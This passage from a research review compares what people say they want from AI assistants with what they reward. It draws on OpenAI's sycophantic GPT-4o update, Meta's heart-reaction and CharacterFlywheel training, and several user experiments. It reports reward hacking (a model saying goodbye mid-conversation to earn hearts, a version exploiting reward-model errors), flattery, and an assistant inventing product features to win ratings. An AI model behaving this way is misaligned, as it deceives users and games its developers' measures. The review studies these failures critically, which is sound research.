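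The reason the public disliked a version that the test group had liked is less clear. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, too small to change an average much. Flattery may also be pleasant in one reply but tiresome after several days, or look worse in someone else's screenshot than in one's own conversation. Each explanation would require a different change to the tests, and OpenAI has not said which is right.

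OpenAI said that under its new release rules, problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when an A/B test looks good and the only contrary evidence is testers' judgement. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, invite some users to try new versions early and comment directly, and announce even subtle updates. The early trials would collect more stated preferences, though only from people interested enough to volunteer.

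### Meta's experiment with love reactions

A controlled experiment at Meta gives better evidence on the effect of a signal's weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to love reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply.

The researchers chose hearts because their meaning is clear, there are enough of them to train on, and people who give them tend to return. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%. This is only a correlation, since someone who likes the chatbot from the start is more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

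Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart. The researchers assembled a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict which replies had received one. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. The researchers then trained new versions with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts.

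| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts for the aggressive version is well established. The moderate version's 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent even though the same person may send many.

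As the last row shows, the aggressive version began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish, the model wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

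People often send a heart reaction as a conversation ends, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and training then made the assistant say goodbye in conversations that were not ending.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a reply containing "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A habit can therefore spread through training even when it adds almost nothing to the result the developers are measuring.

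Reducing the weight limited the problem but did not remove it, because the bias was in the signal itself. The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes in the moderate version, but the share of its replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, so that the model could say goodbye only where a user would expect it.

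The harm to users is less clear. Helpfulness and safety both declined in the researchers' own results, although they say that training on hearts maintained both. The size of the decline in helpfulness is hard to interpret, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the assistant for rightly refusing a request.

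The rise in hearts may not increase retention either. Even if the correlation between hearts and retention were entirely causal, 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies would raise the odds of a user returning by only about 0.02%.

### CharacterFlywheel

Another Meta team tried a wider range of signals on the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model, developed between January 2024 and April 2025. The team trained separate models to predict five reactions to a reply:

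- whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes
- a love reaction
- a thumbs-up
- a thumbs-down
- written feedback

Continuing the conversation is a revealed preference, while the emoji are in-the-moment ratings. The team used only the predictions for continuing and thumbs-up, and gave them a limited role. The main reward came from trained annotators, who read a conversation and picked the more engaging of two replies.

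For each new version, the team took recent conversations and generated several replies to each. Reward models scored the replies, and the team fine-tuned the assistant on the best ones, a method called rejection sampling. The team then used reinforcement learning. The predictions of users' reactions helped rank replies for rejection sampling, but the team left them out of reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling changes the assistant less, because the assistant only learns to imitate replies that an existing model has already written, while reinforcement learning can keep moving it towards whatever earns a higher score.

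Nie and colleagues give four reasons for this caution:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common, so it favours flattery.
- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, attract a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so a model can predict the reaction from the topic and ignore the quality of the reply.
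- A user's mood from earlier in the conversation carries over to the latest reply.

The second reason matches the goodbyes in the love experiment. None of the four reasons requires people to want flattery or long answers. The user may be sincerely pleased with the whole conversation, but developers mistakenly attribute her reaction to the last reply.

The team tested each version for seven days on randomly chosen users. It used two measures of engagement: "breadth", the average share of periods, such as days, in which a user was active, and "depth", the amount of activity among those who were active at all. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Depth alone can mislead because it can rise when light users leave. If half of users send 2 messages a week and half send 20, the average is 11, and driving away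 every light user would raise it to 20. Breadth would fall in that case, so it is reassuring that the two usually rose together.

The team made many other changes, so these gains don't measure how well the preference signals worked. Letting characters create images on request raised breadth by 1.7% in one test, and a different reinforcement learning method raised it by 1.5% in another. Training on conversations with the latest version, rather than with earlier ones, raised depth by 10.6%.

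Version 12 was the exception among the eight. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version, but breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testers, it won only 43.7% of comparisons. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The rule is sensible, but it is based on a single failure, and it is unclear which signal caused that failure. The main reward came from annotators, yet the team cites version 12 as a reason for keeping users' reactions out of reinforcement learning.

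Some bad habits came from the conversations used in training, not from the signal or its weight. Emoji use had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12, so the team tried hiding all emoji from the reward model. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the assistant was copying the style of earlier messages in those conversations, so the team began to clean them too. The team also checks whether features such as length or stock phrases are unusually common in the replies that win comparisons, and releases a version only after safety tests, including tests by people who try to provoke harmful replies.

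Most of the safeguards against over-training help keep the measurement of engagement accurate but do not address whether engagement is a good goal. The team's published list of its most important measures includes needless refusals, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy or whether users thought their time was well spent. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which the team counted as an improvement. In the love experiment, the most visible effect of training on hearts was also a more cheerful tone.

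### Do people prefer a chatbot that takes their side?

The companies' accounts can't show whether users like flattery itself, because each new version differed from the old one in many ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues isolated flattery in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) by randomly assigning people to replies that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

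The researchers first measured how often 11 models approved of users' actions. On general requests for advice, the models approved 48% more often than human advisers. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

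In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In a third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approving replies than after disapproving ones. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

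| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, AI or human adviser (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trusted the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
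| Would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. After disapproving replies, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, and after approving ones, 50% did. People rated replies higher when they thought a human had written them, but approval influenced their judgement just as much when they knew the adviser was an AI. A warmer tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

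In the live chats, people rated the approving chatbot's quality higher by only about a third of a standard deviation, estimated roughly from the confidence interval. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with the approving chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on many such ratings would still learn this modest preference, and reinforcement learning could then amplify it.

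The live chats compared two extremes. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have preferred the first because they enjoyed approval or because they disliked being condemned. The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies for approval. They therefore can't show whether people would prefer flattery to tactful, honest advice, the choice that matters most to a developer.

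The missing baseline also makes it unclear whether the approving chatbot made people less willing to apologise or the disapproving one made them more willing. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so reluctance to apologise is probably a mistake. For the live chats, the researchers asked for ambiguous disputes. Some of those participants may have been right not to apologise, so the lower score doesn't show that the chatbot gave them bad advice.

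Despite these limits, the experiments are good evidence of a problem with the ratings themselves. Participants who imagined a conflict gave higher ratings to replies that sided with someone a large community had judged at fault. Some of them called the approving replies "objective" or "honest". Asking more people the same question won't correct this alone, because a developer can't tell from a quality rating whether the advice was sound or only welcome.

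### Return visits as a measure of success

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it does not aim to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. But it also tracks how regularly they come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Later that year, a spokesperson repeated this reasoning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries and called the aim "healthy engagement". In March 2026, Nie and colleagues defined Meta's goal for its AI characters more plainly, as improving the breadth and depth of engagement.

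Return visits are a better measure than minutes spent for an assistant, since someone who gets a quick answer and leaves should count as a success. But the flattering GPT-4o update also increased daily returns, and Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to go back to the chatbot that took their side. To learn whether people did what they came for, a company would have to ask them or check the outcome.

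A company can also pursue engagement without using it as a reward in training. It can use the return rate to choose among finished versions, as OpenAI reportedly did in April 2025, or set it as a business target. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. That October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. The accompanying memo included a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that staff were under pressure to increase daily use, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on return visits.

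An average return rate can also hide serious problems among a small group. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause their symptoms. A group making up such a small share of users would barely affect the average in an A/B test, and if its members chatted for hours every day, they would count as some of the product's most engaged users. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the finding doesn't establish that heavy use harms them.

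## Experiments comparing what people say they want from an assistant with what they reward

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have compared users' reactions with what the same users said they wanted from an assistant, which OpenAI's and Meta's accounts don't do. The size of the gap the researchers find depends on what they treat as the right answer, which may be a rating, a later choice or how things turned out for the user.

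### The same people, two years apart

Two of the studies use the same participants. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries how important it was to them that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on, and had them write instructions for an ideal assistant. Each participant then held about six conversations. In each, up to four language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

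Afterwards, participants explained their choices by rating the importance of the same qualities. These reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities they had given in the survey, perhaps because of the topics, the models or the design of the task. Kirk and colleagues call the in-the-moment ratings on the slider "contextual preferences" to distinguish them from revealed preferences.

In September 2025 Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of these people to find out whether models trained on their old ratings would suit them better. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

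- **Base** was Llama 3.1, a small open model, as Meta released it.
- **Pooled** was the same model after fine-tuning on everyone's 2023 ratings together.
- **Personalised** was the same model after fine-tuning on those ratings with a label for who had given each one.
- **Prompted** was a Llama model with no extra training that received a written description of the user, either basic demographics or a summary that also covered her preferences.

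The personalised model learns a code for each user, made up of ten "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model reads before the user's message as if they were words. It forms each code by mixing codes from a shared bank, and it learns both the bank and each user's mix, so data from one user can also help it learn the codes of users with similar tastes.

Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of replies, making the one the person rated higher more likely relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training adjusts the model with both the person's own code and a generic code, so the model also learns preferences people tend to share.

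Participants picked a favourite from the four opening replies, then talked with all four models side by side for at least two minutes. They ranked and rated the conversations and bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. They did this for four topics, including their emotional wellbeing. The researchers also recorded attention (which model got the participant's second message first) and how much participants wrote to each model.

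| Measure | Base | Pooled | Personalised | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening reply | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, compared with base | – | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly subscription bid, compared with base | – | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |
| Odds of getting the second message first, relative to base | 1 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| User's messages, compared with base | – | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
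| Characters typed by the user, compared with base | – | +6 | +13 | +1 |

The picks, ratings and bids ranked the models in the same order. The pooled model had three quarters of the personalised model's ratings lead over the base model, so most of the benefit came from learning what people like in general. Attention and writing slightly favoured the personalised model but showed no dislike of the prompted one. The prompted model's poor results may not apply to larger commercial assistants, since the researchers used small open models and did not optimise the prompts.

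### Why ratings and behaviour picked different models

Kirk and colleagues checked how often the same model came first on two measures for a given person and topic. Ratings and subscription bids agreed 72.3% of the time, but explicit measures such as these agreed with behaviour only about 30 to 39% of the time.

Two measures would agree 25% of the time if one of them picked at random among four models. Behaviour therefore agreed with the explicit measures only 5 to 14 percentage points more often than chance. If two measures agree for a real reason in some cases and match by luck in a quarter of the rest, the real agreement covers 7 to 19% of cases for behaviour and explicit measures, compared with 63% for ratings and bids.

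Even two explicit measures of preference don't always agree. When people rated and ranked the same four conversations, the one they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. A behavioural measure is therefore unlikely to match people's ratings much better than their own rankings did.

The low agreement does not show that people secretly preferred models they rated poorly. They had instructions to talk to every model long enough to form an opinion, so they sent about three messages to each one, even those they disliked. Attention depended on a decision people made right after the opening replies, before most of the conversation. People may also write first, or write more, to a model that has misunderstood them.

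The high agreement between ratings and bids is also less impressive than it looks, because people set both on sliders within minutes of each other and nobody bought a subscription. The experiment is good evidence that ratings and behaviour in a short session measure different things, but it can't show which better predicts what people would choose over months of ordinary use.

### What the higher ratings rewarded

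Reply length partly explains which models participants preferred. The fine-tuned models' opening replies were on average 71 characters longer than the other two models', and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant picked a reply by 1.57. When the researchers held length constant, the pooled model's lead shrank substantially, and the prompted model was no longer significantly less popular than the base model in picks and rankings. The personalised model kept a significant lead.

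The researchers also had another language model score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The last column of the table is the product of the first two, a rough estimate of how much each trait could have added to the fine-tuned models' ratings.

| Trait | Increase after fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
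| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

On average, people rated the two fine-tuned models about 7 points higher than the other two. If the associations are causal, which the experiment doesn't establish, sycophancy and relationship-seeking account for about a quarter of that lead, and specificity for somewhat more. Training on ratings therefore made the models more useful and more flattering.

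It is less clear that the friendlier models went against what people had asked for. "Humanness" was one of the main themes in the instructions people wrote in 2023, and 92% of those who returned agreed that their old instructions still reflected what they wanted. They also found it more acceptable to personalise an assistant from people's explicit answers (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than from preferences inferred from such things as chat history or demographics (53).

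### When stated priorities match ratings

Chen and colleagues used the original PRISM data to test whether people who put an attribute, such as creativity, above their other priorities gave it more weight in their ratings. The analysis used 29,347 replies from 21 models and the ratings of 1,396 participants. It compared replies to the same prompt, so differences in question difficulty or in how generously people rated would not affect the result.

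The answer depended on how they measured the attribute. They tried three methods:

- **Text formulas.** They used the variety of vocabulary to measure creativity, for example, and counted numbers and capitalised words to measure how informative a reply was.
- **Fitted combinations.** They combined twelve features of the text, weighted by how well each one predicted people's judgements of an attribute.
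- **Other people's judgements.** Each participant had judged how well her favourite reply did on each attribute. For each model, the researchers averaged the judgements of half the participants, then used the averages to analyse the ratings of the other half.

When other people judged how strong each model was on an attribute, participants' stated priorities matched their ratings. A person who put an attribute one standard deviation above her other priorities gave roughly 0.85 extra points out of 100 to a model that was one standard deviation stronger on it. The figure was 0.00 when text formulas measured the model's strength and 0.33 when fitted combinations did.

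The formulas failed mainly because most of them did not measure what readers noticed. The number of numerals and capitalised words in a reply was almost unrelated to how factual and informative people found it. Longer replies seemed more factual, and replies with lists seemed more helpful. So a person who wants facts may consistently reward the replies that seem factual to her, while a researcher who counts numerals concludes that she ignores her own priorities. Other people's judgements reflect whatever readers respond to, and averaging many of them removes much of the noise.

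The averages for different attributes were very similar, so this effect could still have appeared only because some models were better at everything. To test this, Chen and colleagues matched each priority with the wrong attribute, for example pairing the importance of safety with judgements of creativity. The effect disappeared (−0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis), so people's priorities did predict something specific to the matching attribute.

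The match between what people said they wanted and what they rewarded is real but small. A stated priority added 0.85 points on average, far less than the 5.6 points added by one standard deviation of length. The match is also only with perceived quality, because nobody checked whether the replies were accurate. If readers mistake length for accuracy, someone who values accuracy could reward a long, wrong answer and still appear consistent.

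The researchers learned more about people's preferences on length from specific requests than from general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This fits the results from feeds built through interviews, where people answering specific questions gave details they had left out of their own descriptions.

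Neither kind of statement helped much in predicting which of two replies a person would rate higher. A model given no information about the individual was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's written feedback from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, whereas using a better general model raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in what they rewarded, but about six conversations per person were too few to estimate an individual's taste. That may also be why personalised fine-tuning added so little to pooled fine-tuning in PRISM-X.

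### Choices and instructions in a lottery experiment

Lotteries avoid the problem of measuring a quality such as creativity, because each option consists only of prizes and probabilities. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Their bonus could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Finally, they chose for themselves from 13 new pairs.

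The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 either a person's earlier choices or her instructions and asked it to predict her new choices. It was right 74% of the time with the earlier choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about her. The difference between choices and instructions is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but is only 0.4 of a question out of 13. Two earlier choices were enough for the model to predict as accurately as it did with the instructions, provided they came from the harder or more revealing pairs.

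The researchers argue that people know how to choose but have trouble putting their preferences into words. They had Claude describe each person's preferences based on that person's 13 choices. An agent that saw only this description was right 73% of the time, almost as often as one that saw the choices themselves, so text can convey the information. But Claude inferred the description from the choices, so this does not show that people could have written one by thinking about what they wanted. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own instructions.

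The gap was larger among people whose choices were harder to describe with a simple rule. Someone might take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, but also take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides all the chances of winning in the first by four, so under standard economic theory she should make the same choice in both. People had four opportunities to show this kind of reversal. Among those who showed none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each reversal reduced accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices.

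These reversals also show that an agent can predict someone's choices without serving her interests. An agent that learns her reversal will repeat it. If she saw the two pairs side by side, she might call the reversal a mistake and ask the agent to follow one consistent rule. An agent that had followed such a rule from the start would have served her better, but one of its choices would have counted as wrong in the experiment.

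The researchers had good reason to use people's own new choices as the standard, because they did not tell participants about the comparison and so gave them no reason to make their choices fit their instructions. But earlier and new choices are the same kind of behaviour, which gives choice data an advantage if people's actions differ from what they would endorse. The researchers acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her actions conflict with what she would endorse, for example because she gives too much weight to immediate rewards. Lotteries involve little of the temptation that makes a gossip feed or a flattering assistant a problem.

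The answer a person gets may also depend on the model. When the agent was given both a person's choices and her instructions, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The researchers think this difference may reflect how the two companies train their models, but they did not test this.

### What changes with repeated use

None of the sessions described so far lasted much more than an hour on average. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers asked whether "liking" an assistant (finding it pleasant) and "wanting" it (feeling drawn to use it again) could separate, as they can in addiction.

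Participants were randomly assigned to use one of five versions of the same model. The versions differed in how much relationship-seeking behavior they showed, such as expressing emotion, talking about themselves or claiming to have lived through things. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in varying amounts. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the deliberately cold ones.

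| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sad when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intends to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |

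The warmer versions made people want more AI companionship, but they were no more helpful and had no detectable effect on health. The margins of error rule out all but a small benefit over four weeks. The effects on attachment and the desire for companionship were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

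Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate how much people will like a relationship-seeking assistant later. The preference did shrink, but the relationship-seeking versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so a developer who waited four weeks to ask which version was more engaging would have chosen the same version as one who asked at the start. When people were asked about helpfulness instead, those versions had no advantage, even in the first week.

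The researchers also looked at how each person changed over the month, and classed 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. "Wanting" here means sadness at the end of conversations, which rose in all groups in the final week, when people were about to lose access. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. The published figures imply rates of about 25% for the relationship-seeking versions and 21% for the cold ones, so most people with the pattern would probably have shown it with either. The statistical evidence for the difference is modest (one-sided p = 0.025).

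In the same trial, giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people asked a language model for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the AI, and how useful and competent they thought it was, more than personalisation did. A test that lasts one session would miss those changes.

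### Feedback after the consequences

People can also judge advice wrongly because they don't yet know how it will turn out. A user who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat has to guess whether she will be happy with her purchase, and what the assistant said influences her guess. The assistant can therefore get a better rating by making her too optimistic.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the likely consequences of an assistant's advice before they compare two conversations. During training, another language model simulates what a shopper would buy on that advice and whether the product would meet her needs. The assistant can influence what the simulated shopper buys, but not whether a television she picks has the resolution she wanted.

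The researchers scored each purchase by what they call true utility. Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and the cheapest one costs $800. If she pays $1,000 for an 8K set, her utility is 800/1,000, or 0.8. Buying a set without 8K scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. When they trained a model on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, because the model had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained a model on feedback given after simulated outcomes, both measures rose.

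An AI judge provided the feedback during training, which is a weakness because AI judges can be poor substitutes for individual people. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o read each participant's four conversations and picked that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But Liang and colleagues then tested the trained assistants with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
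|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not reliably distinguish a misleading assistant from a much more honest one. They differed by 0.05, far less than the margin of error of roughly 0.3 with about 100 people in each group. As with ratings of flattering advice, asking more people would not have solved the problem.

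Shopping for a stated requirement is close to an ideal case for this method because the researchers gave each shopper one requirement, hid facts from the shopper that the assistant could see, and could tell with certainty whether the purchase met it. Many consequences are harder to simulate, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. A person who accepts an assistant's view of a quarrel with her sister, and so doesn't apologize, may never learn what an apology would have achieved. Outcomes can also mislead because a sensible gamble sometimes loses. A simulation can reduce this problem by averaging over many possible outcomes, but a user who rates her own experience has only one.

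### What each study treats as the correct answer

The studies can't settle whether stated or revealed preferences are better in general, because they judge success by different standards.

| Study | Correct answer | What could count as a success by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X | People's own picks, ratings and bids in one session | A longer or more flattering reply |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings of replies to the same prompt | A reply that only seems accurate |
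| *Should I State or Should I Show?* | The person's own later choices | A faithful copy of her mistakes |
| Kirk and colleagues, four-week trial | No single one: liking, wanting, helpfulness and health | – |
| Liang and colleagues | A purchase that meets the requirement at a low price | A purchase that fails a need the requirement left out |

Whether an AI agent has learned what people want can depend on the standard used to judge it. Suppose an agent learned what shoppers want from the purchases they made on the misleading assistant's advice. Many of them bought televisions without the resolution they needed, so the agent would infer that they don't care about resolution. If the same assistant advised them again, they would probably make the same mistake. The agent would then predict their choices correctly and succeed by the standard of the lottery experiment. A shopper's written request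 for an 8K television would have predicted her purchase badly, but the agent could have learned from it what she needed.

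## Which lessons carry over from feeds to assistants

Feed trials have generally been larger and longer than experiments on assistants, so developers of assistants have good reason to learn from them. How much they can learn depends on what feeds and assistants have in common.

### How the two settings differ

A feed can only promote posts that someone has already written. If its formula overvalues arguments, users see more of the existing ones, and publishers take time to produce more. An assistant writes new text, so training can push it directly towards whatever the training signal overvalues. For example, Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye in the middle of conversations because farewells happened to coincide with heart reactions. The same flaw in a signal can therefore do more damage in an assistant, and do it sooner. But an assistant can also often produce what someone asks for, whereas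 some people who described an ideal feed got irrelevant posts because Bluesky had too few that matched.

Unlike people who open a feed, people who write to an assistant have usually asked for something in particular. Developers can judge the reply against that request, separately from whether the user enjoyed it. They can test whether code runs, for example. But people also use chatbots for company, role-play and advice about quarrels, where no such check exists, and training on hearts had its largest effect in uses of this kind. The feed evidence probably applies best to those conversations and worst to tasks like tax calculations.

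A feed predicts each viewer's reactions, while fine-tuning changes one model for many users. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a philosophical critique of training on preferences, points out that developers almost always apply RLHF to the pooled choices of many raters, although its inventors designed it for one person. A choice between two replies also doesn't record how much the rater cared. If 60 raters slightly prefer a chatty reply and 40 can't stand it, the reward model scores chatty replies higher, and all 100 get them. Memory and written instructions let an assistant adapt to a user afterwards, but the assistant still starts from the pooled model.

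The length of a session is even harder to interpret for an assistant than for a feed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot whose long conversations help a student but waste the time of an engineer who wants a quick answer. The same person can benefit from a long conversation one day and want a quick answer the next. A therapy chatbot that mostly affirms what people tell it may keep them talking while delaying their progress.

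### Engagement alone is a poor target

Facebook's 2018 formula gave weight to comments, which promoted arguments. In the Twitter audit, users liked the political tweets in their ranked feeds less than those in their chronological feeds. In the trials of feeds with goals chosen by researchers, time spent did not rise and fall with reported experience or polarization.

Applying this to assistants assumes that people can use a chatbot more than they would want to on reflection. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking models gives some support for this assumption when people use chatbots for companionship, since the warmer versions increased people's desire for it without being more helpful or improving their health. The assumption is little more than a guess when people use chatbots for spreadsheets and code.

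When people are free to leave a product, their continued use can show that they benefit from it, but only if they can discover when it is bad for them. Defenders of engagement can cite YouTube, where removing clickbait reduced clicks at first but later raised retention. But someone who takes an assistant's poor advice about a quarrel may never find out that it was poor, and the flattering version of GPT-4o made users more likely to return each day.

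The best-documented failures of assistants also followed training on in-the-moment ratings (thumbs-ups and hearts). A developer who had read only the feed research might have recommended replacing engagement metrics with such ratings. For assistants, the warning about engagement has to cover any quick reaction that a developer can easily collect and then optimise for heavily.

### Removing optimisation is not the same as improving it

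When researchers removed engagement ranking for Facebook and Instagram users, untrustworthy sources took up more of the feed and polarization did not fall. On X, switching ranking on shifted users' opinions, and switching it off did not reverse the shift. Feeds built for a particular purpose did better on some of the measures they were meant to improve.

Assistants have no obvious equivalent of a chronological feed. The closest would be a model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences, and none of the experiments gave people one. Participants in PRISM-X preferred fine-tuned models to the base version, but the base version was a chat model Meta had already tuned. The lesson therefore applies to assistants mainly by analogy. OpenAI's experience in 2025 is loosely consistent with it, since the version the company restored lacked the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down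 ratings but was, by some accounts, still too flattering.

The best counterexample also comes from Facebook. When the company cut the weight on "angry" reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation and were no less active. Unlike a chronological feed, which drops the whole ranking formula, this change removed one bad term and kept the others. A developer who finds that rewarding thumbs-ups teaches an assistant to flatter users could sensibly drop that signal, as long as the remaining rewards still separate good replies from bad ones.

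### The method of asking matters

The preferences people state depend on how and when they are asked. This lesson depends least on analogy because researchers have tested it directly on assistants. With feeds, asking people what they would ideally read led to different recommendations from asking what they wanted to read, and interviewing them brought out details they had left out of their own descriptions. With assistants, shoppers rated a misleading adviser about as highly as a more honest one until they learned how their purchases had turned out.

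It is less clear whether the specific questions carry over. None of the assistant experiments asked people which reply they would ideally want. A question that works for an article someone reads in ten minutes may not work for a plan they follow for a year. The interviews also produced a separate feed for each person, while a developer has to use many people's answers to train one model.

Better questions may matter less than better models. In the original PRISM data, a better general model improved predictions of people's choices far more than their written feedback did. A company can also choose a question that will produce the answer it wants, as Cunningham's account of platforms shows. Developers could limit this by publishing the question and fixing its wording before they see any answers.

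### A system shapes its later data

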